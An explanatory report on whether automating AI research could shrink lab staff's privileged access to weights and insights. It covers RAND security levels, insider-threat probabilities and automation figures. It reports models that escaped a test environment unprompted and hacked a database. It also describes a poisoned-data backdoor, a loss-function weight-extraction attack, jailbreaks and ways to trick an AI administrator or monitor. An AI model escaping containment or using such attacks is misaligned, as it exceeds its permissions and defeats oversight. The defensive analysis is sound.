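# Automation of AI research and its implications for lab structure and access control

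## What is privileged access to a frontier AI system, and why do so many people have it?

A frontier AI system is a model at or near the highest capability yet reached, whether or not the public can use it. A handful of companies, usually called labs, build such systems; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Most people use these systems through a chat window, sending text and getting text back. Some lab employees have privileged access, which is permission to do things like copy the model, alter its training, run versions that the public never sees, or read the research behind it.

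The labs now hand part of their research to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Some forecasters and security researchers expect this to let a lab shrink the group with privileged access from a thousand or more people to a hundred or fewer, which would make theft and espionage harder. How plausible that is depends on what the access consists of and why people have it.

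### What a lab has to protect

A lab makes a language model by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips, using enormous amounts of text and other data. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. Further training turns the model into a usable assistant and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests.

A model's weights are the finished product of its training, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why this makes them an attractive target. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately, at the prices of the time. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture,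 the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

Besides the weights, a lab's assets include its algorithmic insights, which are the methods and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They also include its training code and data, unreleased models, versions of its models without safeguards, and the systems that train, test and monitor models. These systems deserve the same care as the other assets, because a person who can edit the monitoring logs can hide almost anything else.

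### Five kinds of access

**Copying the weights.** A dishonest employee with read access to the weights could sell them or pass them to a foreign government. The lab could no longer monitor that copy, and the new owner could train away the model's refusals. Yet ordinary work has required this access. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) gives its users the full weights. Engineers who set up a new data centre also need to copy them.

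**Using an unguarded model.** An employee can also misuse a model without taking the model file. Researchers who measure a model's dangerous abilities often work with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the guardrails of the public release, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a 2026 news article. A malicious employee could try to get such a model to run a large cyberattack, and some models without guardrails have already broken into another company's systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had, without being asked to, escaped from a test environment and broken into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

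**Changing how a model is trained.** *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which poisoned training data causes a deployed model to leak secrets when it meets a trigger. An employee could also weaken a model's refusals or secretly spoil colleagues' experiments. This permission is hard to withhold because AI research consists mostly of altering data, rewards and training code. It can also make it possible to copy a model. RAND warns that an engineer who can run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) can use the returned scores to extract the weights. RAND's framework addresses theft but not tampering, so any protection it gives against sabotage is incidental.

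**Knowing the designs.** An employee who understands a new training method can explain it to a competitor without taking any files. A competitor with enough chips and engineers can then use the method in every model it builds afterwards. According to RAND, the people whose work has depended on this knowledge include researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add the operations and IT staff who put a technique into practice.

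**Authorising a run or a release.** Someone has to approve each large job on the computing cluster and each model launch. A dishonest approver could start an unrecorded training run, release a model that had failed its safety tests, or approve a copy of the weights that no data centre needs. Managers usually hold this power, and they may have no technical access. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Transformer points out that the law sets no minimum standard for what they describe.

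One person often has several kinds of privileged access at once. A senior researcher who debugs a training run may be able to read the weights, query the unfinished model, change the training code and explain the whole design from memory.

### Four ideas from security practice

*Least privilege* is the rule that each account gets only the permissions its owner needs for their job. For example, a recruiter can open applicants' files but not the training code.

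*Compartmentalisation* divides information, people and systems so that each person can access only what their work requires. For example, the team that cleans the training data never learns the architecture of the next model.

*Multi-party authorisation* means that a sensitive action goes ahead only when more than one person has approved it. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to security-relevant code, with no "force submit" button to bypass them. For stricter protection levels, it also recommends a delay of at least 24 hours. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose a change from one at night and approve it from the other before anyone woke up.

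An *insider threat* is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, by choice or under pressure. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the example of a Chinese national arrested that year over AI code taken from Google.

According to RAND, recruiting an insider is easier than most people imagine because recruiters don't have to reveal who they work for. They can offer a plan to slow AI down to an employee who thinks it is moving too fast, or a plan for openness to one who thinks the lab is too secretive. Other employees give in to threats against themselves or their families. An outsider who takes control of an employee's laptop also gains that employee's permissions. Each additional person with access therefore increases the risk of both recruitment and hacking.

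### RAND's attackers and security levels

To judge how much protection is enough, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights. It sorted attackers into five "operational capacities" (OC) and defined a matching security level (SL) for each. The figures for each capacity describe the effort behind a single operation.

| Attacker capacity | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
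|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with fewer resources and real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, with state infrastructure | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
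| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of basic precautions such as using strong passwords, updating software promptly, and keeping weights on servers and off laptops. Protection against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a lab at SL2, begins at SL3. At SL4, a lab keeps the weights on physically separate machines and vets the people with direct access about as strictly as the American military vets those who handle nuclear weapons. SL5 requires, among other things, that nobody ever work with the system alone. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

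The experts also estimated how likely each method was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. They gave an OC3 operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance of advancing a theft through bribery or persuasion, and an OC5 operation more than 80 per cent. They put the chance of success from planting an agent among job applicants at no more than 20 per cent for OC3 and more than 80 per cent for OC5. These figures are rounded averages of opinion rather than data on actual break-ins, and the experts disagreed more about stronger attackers. Still, the estimates show why technical defences alone would leave a large gap.

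RAND's SL3 recommendations include limiting how many people have access to the weights. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies.

The number of people with access matters even when the channel is restricted. In RAND's illustration, each approved researcher can take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a single thief would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. If all 100 researchers colluded, or if someone hacked all their accounts, it would take ten months. RAND also advises defenders to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the file, because compressed or partial copies may work well enough. That would reduce the time to a month. A cap on total outflow would prevent this, but RAND's example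 cap, under 1 per cent of the weights per year, would leave the 100 researchers less than ten gigabytes a year to share.

RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab reduces that number aggressively, for example to "the low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the lost productivity. RAND did not resolve the disagreement, but it held that better interfaces would considerably ease the trade-off between security and productivity, because researchers who only need the model's answers can get them without being able to read the weights.

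### Why designs are harder to guard than weights

All of these measures rely on the fact that weights are very large files, so moving them takes time and leaves traces, and that a lab can keep them in a few places under central control.

Algorithmic insights have neither property. They sit in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to carry away. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or small talk at a party. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent such leaks, and a lab can't take knowledge back from an employee who leaves.

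Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but a stolen method is of little use to a thief who cannot train models. For a rival state or company that can train them, the method may be more valuable than any single model because it improves all the later ones.

So many people hold privileged access partly out of habit. Aschenbrenner claimed in 2024 that thousands of people across the labs could reach the most important secrets, although probably only dozens at a given lab needed the key details of any one breakthrough. He was arguing for a crackdown and offered no count, so the numbers are an insider's impression. His comparison with quantitative trading firms is more useful. Those firms keep their secrets, even though people in the business told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor their whole advantage. RAND also found that most uses of a model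 do not require free access to its weights, which suggests that labs have been granting that access partly because their tools were built that way.

The rest of this access is necessary for people's work, more so for insights than for model weights. A lab can let researchers use the weights through an interface without giving them the file, but it can't withhold a training method from the people improving it, because they have to understand it.

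## How could automating research reduce the number of people who need access?

If AI agents did the work of improving a training method, most researchers would no longer have to understand it, and a lab could stop sharing it with them. The same reasoning covers other jobs that come with dangerous permissions, such as running the servers that hold the model weights. The argument has four premises:

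1. Agents can do the tasks for which people have needed privileged access.
2. People can direct the agents and judge their work without holding that access themselves.
3. The lab then actually takes the access away.
4. When fewer people hold access, theft becomes less likely.

Whether agents can do the tasks is a technical question, and whether people can direct them without the old permissions is mostly a technical question too. Management decides whether to withdraw those permissions. The claim about theft depends on what attackers do as well as on what the lab does. Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. For example, a lab whose agents write all the code is no safer from theft if a thousand engineers keep their old permissions.

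### Which access people could give up

A lab may be able to reduce the number of people with access to model weights before research is automated. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes Tinker, a service that lets researchers train a large model without touching its weights. Tinker is made by the company Thinking Machines and works on openly available models. A researcher asks the server to attach a small set of extra adjustable numbers (a LoRA) to the model, whose own weights stay fixed, then sends training examples and a formula for scoring the model's answers. The server calculates how to adjust the LoRA, makes the adjustment on request, and lets the researcher question the altered model. Researchers can carry out most standard training algorithms by repeating these steps.

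Redwood Research guesses that 90 per cent of the frontier-lab researchers who fine-tune models (train an existing model further) do it with scripts that run on machines holding the weights. These researchers could save a copy of the weights, split it into fragments and take them out one at a time. If the lab offered only an interface like Tinker's, they would first have to hack the server. Most work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could go through the interface. Work on pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text) mostly uses small models, which are less dangerous to expose. Interpretability research is the main kind of work that fits neither case.

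These are an outsider's informed guesses, and Thinking Machines had given Redwood early access to the product. The design is also open to the extraction attack that RAND warned of, because researchers supply their own scoring formula, so a lab would have to limit or monitor their queries. But even if one researcher in ten still needed direct access to the weights, the lab would have removed most of the access without automating any research.

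No such interface can hide a training algorithm from the researcher who wrote it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation to protect algorithmic insights, so that most people see only part of a method. Agents could take this further, because an agent could invent a method without any researcher having to learn it.

A manager could ask agents to make training cheaper and look only at the resulting costs, but somebody has to decide whether to trust the result before the lab spends a lot of money on a training run that uses it. A person who checks the agents' code closely enough to catch a subtle mistake will learn the method. If the lab wants fewer people to know its insights than careful checking requires, it has to check less carefully. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner guessed that dozens of people at a lab need the details of a given breakthrough, but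 he was writing about human research. Nobody knows the equivalent number for research by agents.

### Four ways to use AI against insider threats

Buck Shlegeris's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024) gives the most detailed account of how AI could replace trust in people. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, had been studying how to guard against untrustworthy AI systems and asked what would happen if a lab applied the same techniques to its human staff. He argues that many good security policies already exist but take too much labour, and that cheap AI labour would make them practical.

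*Monitoring* means that an AI reviews everything an employee does on sensitive systems. It checks each command, along with the surrounding context, before the command runs. If the command looks very suspicious, the AI blocks it and alerts a colleague. If it looks only somewhat suspicious, the AI lets it run and flags it for later review without telling the employee. This resembles multi-party authorisation, but an AI reviews every command, which no company could afford to have a second person do.

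*Trust displacement* means having an AI do a task that needs dangerous permissions, so that the lab can take those permissions away from people. Shlegeris's example is system administration, the job of configuring and repairing an organisation's computers. Administrators normally run commands themselves, and those commands can copy or delete almost anything. Under trust displacement, an administrator writes a request in plain English, such as "free up space on this server", and an AI administrator writes and runs the commands. A dishonest administrator can write a harmful command that looks harmless to a monitor, but tricking the AI into writing one through an English request should be much harder.

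*Fine-grained permission management* means applying least privilege in far more detail than people have patience for. SELinux, a set of security tools for the Linux operating system, lets an organisation specify exactly what each program may do. According to Shlegeris, almost nobody outside the military uses it because configuring it is so annoying. Somebody has to write perhaps a hundred lines of permissions for one script, run the script, watch it fail and work out which permission was missing. An AI could do this quickly, and the tedium wouldn't deter it.

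*AI investigation of alerts* could let a lab follow up far more of them. Companies already have software that detects unusual events, such as a server sending data to an unfamiliar address, but finding out why an event happened can take hours of reading code, which AI could do instead.

Of these, only trust displacement reduces the number of people who hold a permission. Fine-grained permissions reduce what each holder can do, while monitoring and investigation make the lab more likely to catch a thief. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats*, a later post by Shlegeris, describes a similar idea at ordinary software companies, which build tools that offer engineers a menu of actions known to be safe, so that the engineers rarely need to run their own code on live systems. An AI administrator does the same job without anyone having to write the menu in advance.

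Shlegeris assumed that the AI systems doing the guarding were not themselves trying to cause harm, and he was "very unsure" whether the techniques would greatly reduce overall risk. He also worried about jailbreaks, messages that trick a model into ignoring its rules. He thought a spy would find them hard to develop because the lab could fire anyone whose first attempt failed, though the spy could practise on public models at home.

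### What readers said in reply

One commenter on Shlegeris's post, who wrote from experience of access management, agreed that AI would help but doubted that it would make security easy. An AI can only investigate what the organisation has recorded, and recording everything is expensive. Many organisations, for example, don't log their computers' requests to look up internet addresses because there are so many. Partial logging leaves gaps that an insider can find. An engineer who knows that the AI reads the command line can do the same thing from inside a programming tool.

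The same reader saw workplace culture as the bigger obstacle. Somebody has to find ways for people to do their jobs with fewer permissions than their current way of working requires, and people dislike changing how they work, especially when the new way has more steps. Labs in a hurry will find it hard to insist, since a researcher irritated by the rules can threaten to join a competitor. But the reader thought staff would give up the old method voluntarily if asking an AI administrator were faster than doing the task by hand. That seems plausible for routine administration, and it is probably the best reason to expect AI to succeed where earlier security efforts met resistance.

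Another reader objected that the security AI itself becomes a target. Intelligence agencies prize system administrators because one administrator's account gives access to many systems, and an AI administrator's would give access to more. An insider could persuade the AI to grant permissions, delete logs or invent evidence against a colleague who had noticed something. The reader added that a lab can test whether its research agents have built a better model, but a security system that has passed every test so far may still have a flaw that the first serious attacker exploits.

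This objection is more serious for trust displacement than the objection about logging, because trust displacement gives one system the permissions that used to belong to many people. An attacker no longer has to recruit an administrator and can instead try to fool the AI from any account allowed to send it requests. Shlegeris suggested a partial defence in which the lab withholds any text the suspect could have written when an AI investigates an alert. That can't work for an AI administrator, because its job is to read requests from staff. A lab could still require a second person to approve the riskiest requests, but that would keep more people involved.

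### Whether a lab would take the access away

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has already tried to shrink its group of insiders by automating their work. Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents from the agency in 2013, had been one of its roughly 1,000 system administrators. That August, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that it would cut about 90 per cent of them to reduce the number of people with access to secrets, The Fiscal Times reported. ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* gave the target as 100 people and quoted Alexander's explanation that staff had been "doing things that machines are probably better at doing".

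In *Protecting Against Leakers* (2013), the security writer Bruce Schneier approved of the plan but thought it came too late. He thought an organisation's best defence was to limit the number of trusted people. Snowden's job had required access to many systems and everything on them, so he could copy documents he had no need to see.

Three years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) assessed seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had begun after the leak. It found that the agency had fully implemented two, partly implemented two, and failed at three, including the effort to reduce the number of users with privileged access.

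Before the leak, the NSA didn't know how many privileged users it had. It had tracked them in a spreadsheet, which it could no longer produce. It declared the reduction complete in July 2013 but could not show the DoD Office of Inspector General how many users it had removed. It took privileged access from a group of users and made them apply again with a justification. Once they began to re-enrol, the number of privileged users rose steadily and was still rising in 2016. The agency also made all the staff who were allowed to move data on removable drives reapply. It counted the applications, called the result a reduction, and then approved more people over the next 12 months.

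The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy and of any way to measure progress. The NSA replied that it had had to act urgently, that its many layers of defence had reduced the risk significantly, and that its work changed from day to day. The published audit omits the numbers and counts all privileged users, so we can't tell from it how many of the 1,000 administrators kept their jobs. It does show how the third premise can fail. Even an agency that specialises in secrecy and had just suffered a disastrous leak ended up with more privileged users after announcing that automation would reduce its number of insiders.

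An AI lab has weaker reasons to persist. Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that a security measure that slows research by 10 per cent may put a lab behind its rivals even if the country as a whole would benefit. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on AI companies' safety plans, expected labs to drop their plans for strong security because of the cost, and noted that their safety policies explicitly allow this.

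### The *AI 2027* forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, gives the best-known numbers for how far a lab might shrink its group of insiders. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, represents the leading American lab. Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) explains the scenario's security assumptions.

Dean defines a privileged-access employee as anyone with authorised access to more than 10 per cent of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive text from the past 30 days. Two kilobytes is roughly 350 words, so an employee who can read one page of the lab's best recent ideas qualifies. A compromised employee is a privileged one who is actively leaking to the other side, as a spy or under coercion. The definition of privileged access concerns algorithmic insights, and Dean separately assumes that about 1,000 employees at the leading American labs could work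 with model weights in 2024.

| Date | Privileged-access employees at OpenBrain | Compromised employees | Share compromised | Assumed speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.05 times |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.7% | 1.3 times |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 2 times |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 5 times |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 25 times |
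| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 1,000 times |

Dean starts with a spy share of 0.5 per cent, roughly his estimate for the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He assumes the share doubles by 2026 as foreign governments take more interest. He then expects headcount to fall through "a combination of firing and information siloing". In his timetable the group is largest in December 2026, so the cuts have yet to begin.

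In the scenario, the number of people with access falls because China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, which brings in the American government, and because automation advances far enough for the company to isolate most of its staff without stopping research. The column on research speed shows how much automation the forecast depends on. OpenBrain makes its largest cut while research goes from twice to five times its normal speed, and gets down to 100 people when research is a thousand times faster than normal. Dean gives no estimate for a case where agents help a great deal but research only doubles or triples in speed.

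The forecast also relies on polls of security professionals at two workshops. In a January 2025 poll of ten participants, the estimated chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person was 51 per cent, even if the project selected its staff to avoid this. The estimate for a Chinese project was 32 per cent. At the November 2024 workshop, 17 of 27 respondents agreed that no company would reach SL5 protection for its weights without both legal pressure and government help. Fifteen of the 27 doubted that the government could get a whole AI project to SL5 within six months, even if it made this its top defence priority.

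Polls this small show little beyond the opinions of the people in the room. The poll about spies also concerned a government project, which can vet people in ways that a company can't. Dean presents the headcounts as estimates that fit the scenario, and he calls many of his predictions highly uncertain. The headcounts describe one route to a small group but can't show that labs will take it.

### How much a smaller group would help

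The fourth premise, that fewer people with access means less theft, can be expressed mathematically. Suppose each person with access has the same probability *p* of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* people is compromised is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People with access | At least one compromised, if *p* is 0.5% | At least one compromised, if *p* is 1% | Two or more compromised, if *p* is 0.5% |
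|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% | 26% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 9% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% | under 1% |

Cutting the number of people with access barely changes the chance of having a compromised insider while the group remains large. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised, a group of 2,000 almost certainly includes at least one such person, and a group of 1,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance of including none. Cuts begin to matter when the expected number of compromised people (group size times each person's chance of being compromised) falls to about one, which here means 200 people. A reduction to 100 therefore lowers the risk much more than a reduction to 1,000.

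Even 100 people is a lot under Dean's security levels, which require a 95 per cent chance of stopping the attacker. If one compromised insider is enough to leak an important insight, a lab with *p* at 0.5 per cent could give access to only ten people. To give access to 100, it would have to cut *p* to 0.05 per cent, a tenth of the assumed rate. Dean's table shows no compromised employees remaining in December 2027, but at his starting rate a group of 100 would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one.

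Reducing the number of people with access helps more when a thief needs an accomplice. If copying the weights takes two people's approval, going from 1,000 people to 100 cuts the chance that the lab employs two compromised insiders from 96 to 9 per cent (last column of the table). The two would also need to find each other or share a handler. Requiring two approvals does not protect an insight that one person can memorise.

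All of these figures depend on *p*, which nobody has measured at an AI lab. The workshop poll implies a value slightly below Dean's. A 51 per cent chance among 200 people corresponds to a *p* of about 0.36 per cent, which gives 30 per cent for a group of 100 and 7 per cent for a group of 20. Schneier gives a reason to assume a much lower value. As many as four million people held top-secret clearances or higher in 2013, and he was surprised that there hadn't been dozens more leakers like Snowden. Forty such leakers among four million people would be one in 100,000, and at that rate a lab with 1,000 insiders would have only a 1 per cent chance of employing one. But that rate leaves out successful spies, who never go public as Snowden did, and most clearance holders know nothing that a foreign government would pay much for. The true figure for a frontier lab is therefore probably well above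 one in 100,000, but the evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

Shrinking the group would also change *p*, because a lab can choose its most trusted people, check them more thoroughly and watch them more closely when there are only 100 of them. A lab could afford background checks for a much larger group. At the $4,000 that Schneier gives for a top-secret clearance, clearing 2,000 people would cost $8 million, a small sum for a lab that spends many times that on one training run. Continuous monitoring is harder to extend to thousands of people, and so are arrangements like two-person control, which Schneier says can double staff costs. *Situational Awareness* notes that some of the strongest tools, such as threatening leakers with prison, belong to governments.

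An attacker can also concentrate its effort on a smaller group. The most capable attackers RAND describes have up to $1 billion for a single operation, which is $500,000 per insider for a group of 2,000 and $10 million per insider for a group of 100. Suppose an agency's effort would compromise 0.5 per cent of a group of 1,000, or five people, and the same effort aimed at 100 people would also compromise five. Then *p* would rise to 5 per cent, and the chance of at least one compromised insider would still be over 99 per cent, so shrinking the group would not have reduced the risk. This is the worst case, because recruitment doesn't improve in proportion to money and some people refuse any offer. But the table still overstates the benefit against a determined state, which is the attacker the small group is intended to guard against.

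Cases may not be independent either, because one flaw in the vetting process could let in several spies, and one recruiter could work through a circle of friends. Suppose a foreign agency has an even chance of finding such a flaw, and that 1 per cent of insiders end up working for it if it does and none if it doesn't. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one compromised insider is about 50 per cent for 1,000 people and 32 per cent for 100. Cutting the group from 1,000 to 100 therefore reduces the risk much less than in the table.

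The formula also leaves out people who have just lost their access but still remember what they learned. A reader of Schneier's essay doubted that it was wise to anger so many insiders and then throw them out. Dean's definition excludes them after 30 days because their knowledge is no longer recent. That makes sense if research is moving a thousand times faster than normal, but near the normal pace, a month-old training method is still worth stealing.

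Some thefts don't require a privileged employee. Dean thinks that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important insights from a lab with the relaxed security of 2024, and that attackers could break into the messaging platform where researchers discuss their work. Limiting these insights to fewer researchers doesn't change the cleaner's access, though the cleaner may see less on screens and whiteboards. The agents aren't counted in *n* either, and they would now hold many of the permissions that people had given up.

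## How much of AI research is automated now?

At Anthropic, AI agents now write most of the code and lead about a quarter of the research work under human supervision. People still choose what to research and approve the results. These figures are relevant to the first premise of the argument for a smaller group, that agents can do the tasks for which people have needed privileged access. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide for themselves what to measure and release.

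*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, collects the companies' latest figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains how the company calculated some of its figures. The most extensive outside check is a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

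| Measure | Company | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research work that AI leads (AL4) | Anthropic | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Research work at AL3 or above | Anthropic | – | Over 90%, August 2026 |
| Merged code written by AI | Anthropic | Over 80%, mid-2026 | Over 90%, November 2026 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | 5.7, November 2026 |
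| Successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person had to intervene | OpenAI | – | Over half, in the six months before September 2026 |
| Speed at which models improve | Anthropic, assessed by METR | 1, March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2, October 2026 |

The share of code written by AI, the hours agents work, their success rate and the speed of research progress can change independently. For example, a researcher might ask ten agents to find a faster way to train a model and leave them running for eight hours. If nine fail and one finds a small improvement, the agents have written all of the code and worked ten workdays to the researcher's one, but their success rate is 10 per cent. If the improvement doesn't work on larger models, the lab's progress hasn't sped up.

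### Automation levels

Anthropic's index uses six automation levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large chunks of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), a person makes a high-level request and the agent completes most of the task. The person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

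For example, a researcher might want to know whether removing duplicate web pages from the training data improves a model. At AL3, she tells an agent to write the filter, checks it, chooses a model size for the test, has the agent run the test and interprets the results. At AL4, she asks the question, and the agent comes back with a filter, a test and an answer for her to approve.

The two shares in the table imply that more than 64 per cent of Anthropic's research work was at AL3 in August 2026. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic did not find its model Claude working fully autonomously in any measured part of its research.

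Anthropic had its own models assign the levels. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how much correction counts as close direction, so small changes in what people did could account for some of the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent. OpenAI also reports that its researchers are delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so the direction of the change is more credible than the exact share.

Automation can also vary widely between research areas, but Anthropic has published only company-wide totals. Pistillo and colleagues warn that agents may already lead every step of some lines of research while people remain involved in most work on average. A lab could withdraw people's permissions in such an area long before the company's average approached 100 per cent.

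At AL4 a person still approves the output, even if people look at only a tiny fraction of what agents do along the way. The index therefore doesn't support Pistillo and colleagues' interpretation of the 26 per cent as a sign that labs are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including those about safety and deployment. Pistillo and colleagues also report that people still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

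### Share of code

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code (code accepted into its shared codebase). By June 2026 the share had passed 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The headline figure was the leadership's estimate for all code, including scripts and experiments that are never merged. By November, Claude's share of merged code had also passed 90 per cent.

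This measure can't rise much further and was never a good guide to productivity. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90 per cent of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. For example, an engineer who would never have spent a day building a chart viewer for one experiment can now have one in minutes.

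*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June report on its use of Claude, put the code output of the company's engineers at eight times the 2024 level. The Decoder reported that Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, so that each piece of research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take a share *c* of researchers' time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, a piece of research that took one day now takes (1 − *c*) + *c*/*s* days. Even if coding becomes instantaneous, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *c*), which is two if coding took half of researchers' time.

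On these assumptions, code output could rise eightfold only if coding used to take at least seven-eighths of everyone's time, which is hard to believe of a research company. More likely, AI has also sped up some of the other work, or engineers are writing a lot of code that wasn't worth their time before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

### Agent hours

OpenAI adds up the running time of the agents in its research organisation, including agents launched by other agents, and converts the total into eight-hour workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agent time for each person's working day. The November figure of 5.7 agent-workdays is about 46 hours. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked.

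AI use varies widely among OpenAI's researchers. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's chart shows the median near zero in February and around $150 in June and early July, before it rose sharply. Part of that increase could come from researchers switching to a more expensive model.

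Agent time is also a poor proxy for human work, since an agent may finish a day's work in ten minutes or spend all night on a dead end. Pistillo and colleagues cite an extreme case: OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equation, a famous problem in mathematics. That is 110,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. A few projects like it would multiply the company's ratio even if researchers did the rest of their work as before.

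A count of running agents would also miss the time they spend waiting for people. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to reply, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues quote, so people are evidently still holding up a lot of the work.

### Task success

OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with its agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of various lengths. The classifier also recorded whether a person had to step in, and the figure for 4–8 hour tasks comes from those records.

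OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed much of the open-ended research, where it can take weeks to learn whether an idea was good. Researchers also choose to hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage. The success rates therefore apply to the work that OpenAI already delegates and would probably be lower for the rest.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) divides AI research into scientists' tasks, such as choosing hypotheses and interpreting surprising results, and engineers' tasks, such as fixing bugs and monitoring experiments. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At that time, AI was most useful for engineering. OpenAI's figures for 2026 show a similar pattern. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agents' output in January.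 Technical help and experiment monitoring have grown considerably since then, while high-level planning remains a very small fraction of the output.

The technical help is the part closest to the system administration that Shlegeris hoped to hand to AI. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents can apparently do this work well enough that researchers prefer them to human help. But when an agent repairs an experiment using the researcher's own account, nobody's permissions change.

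In one Anthropic test, Claude has to make a piece of training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold a year later, The Decoder reported. An experienced researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Because speed can be measured automatically, an agent can try thousands of variations without anyone having to judge the results.

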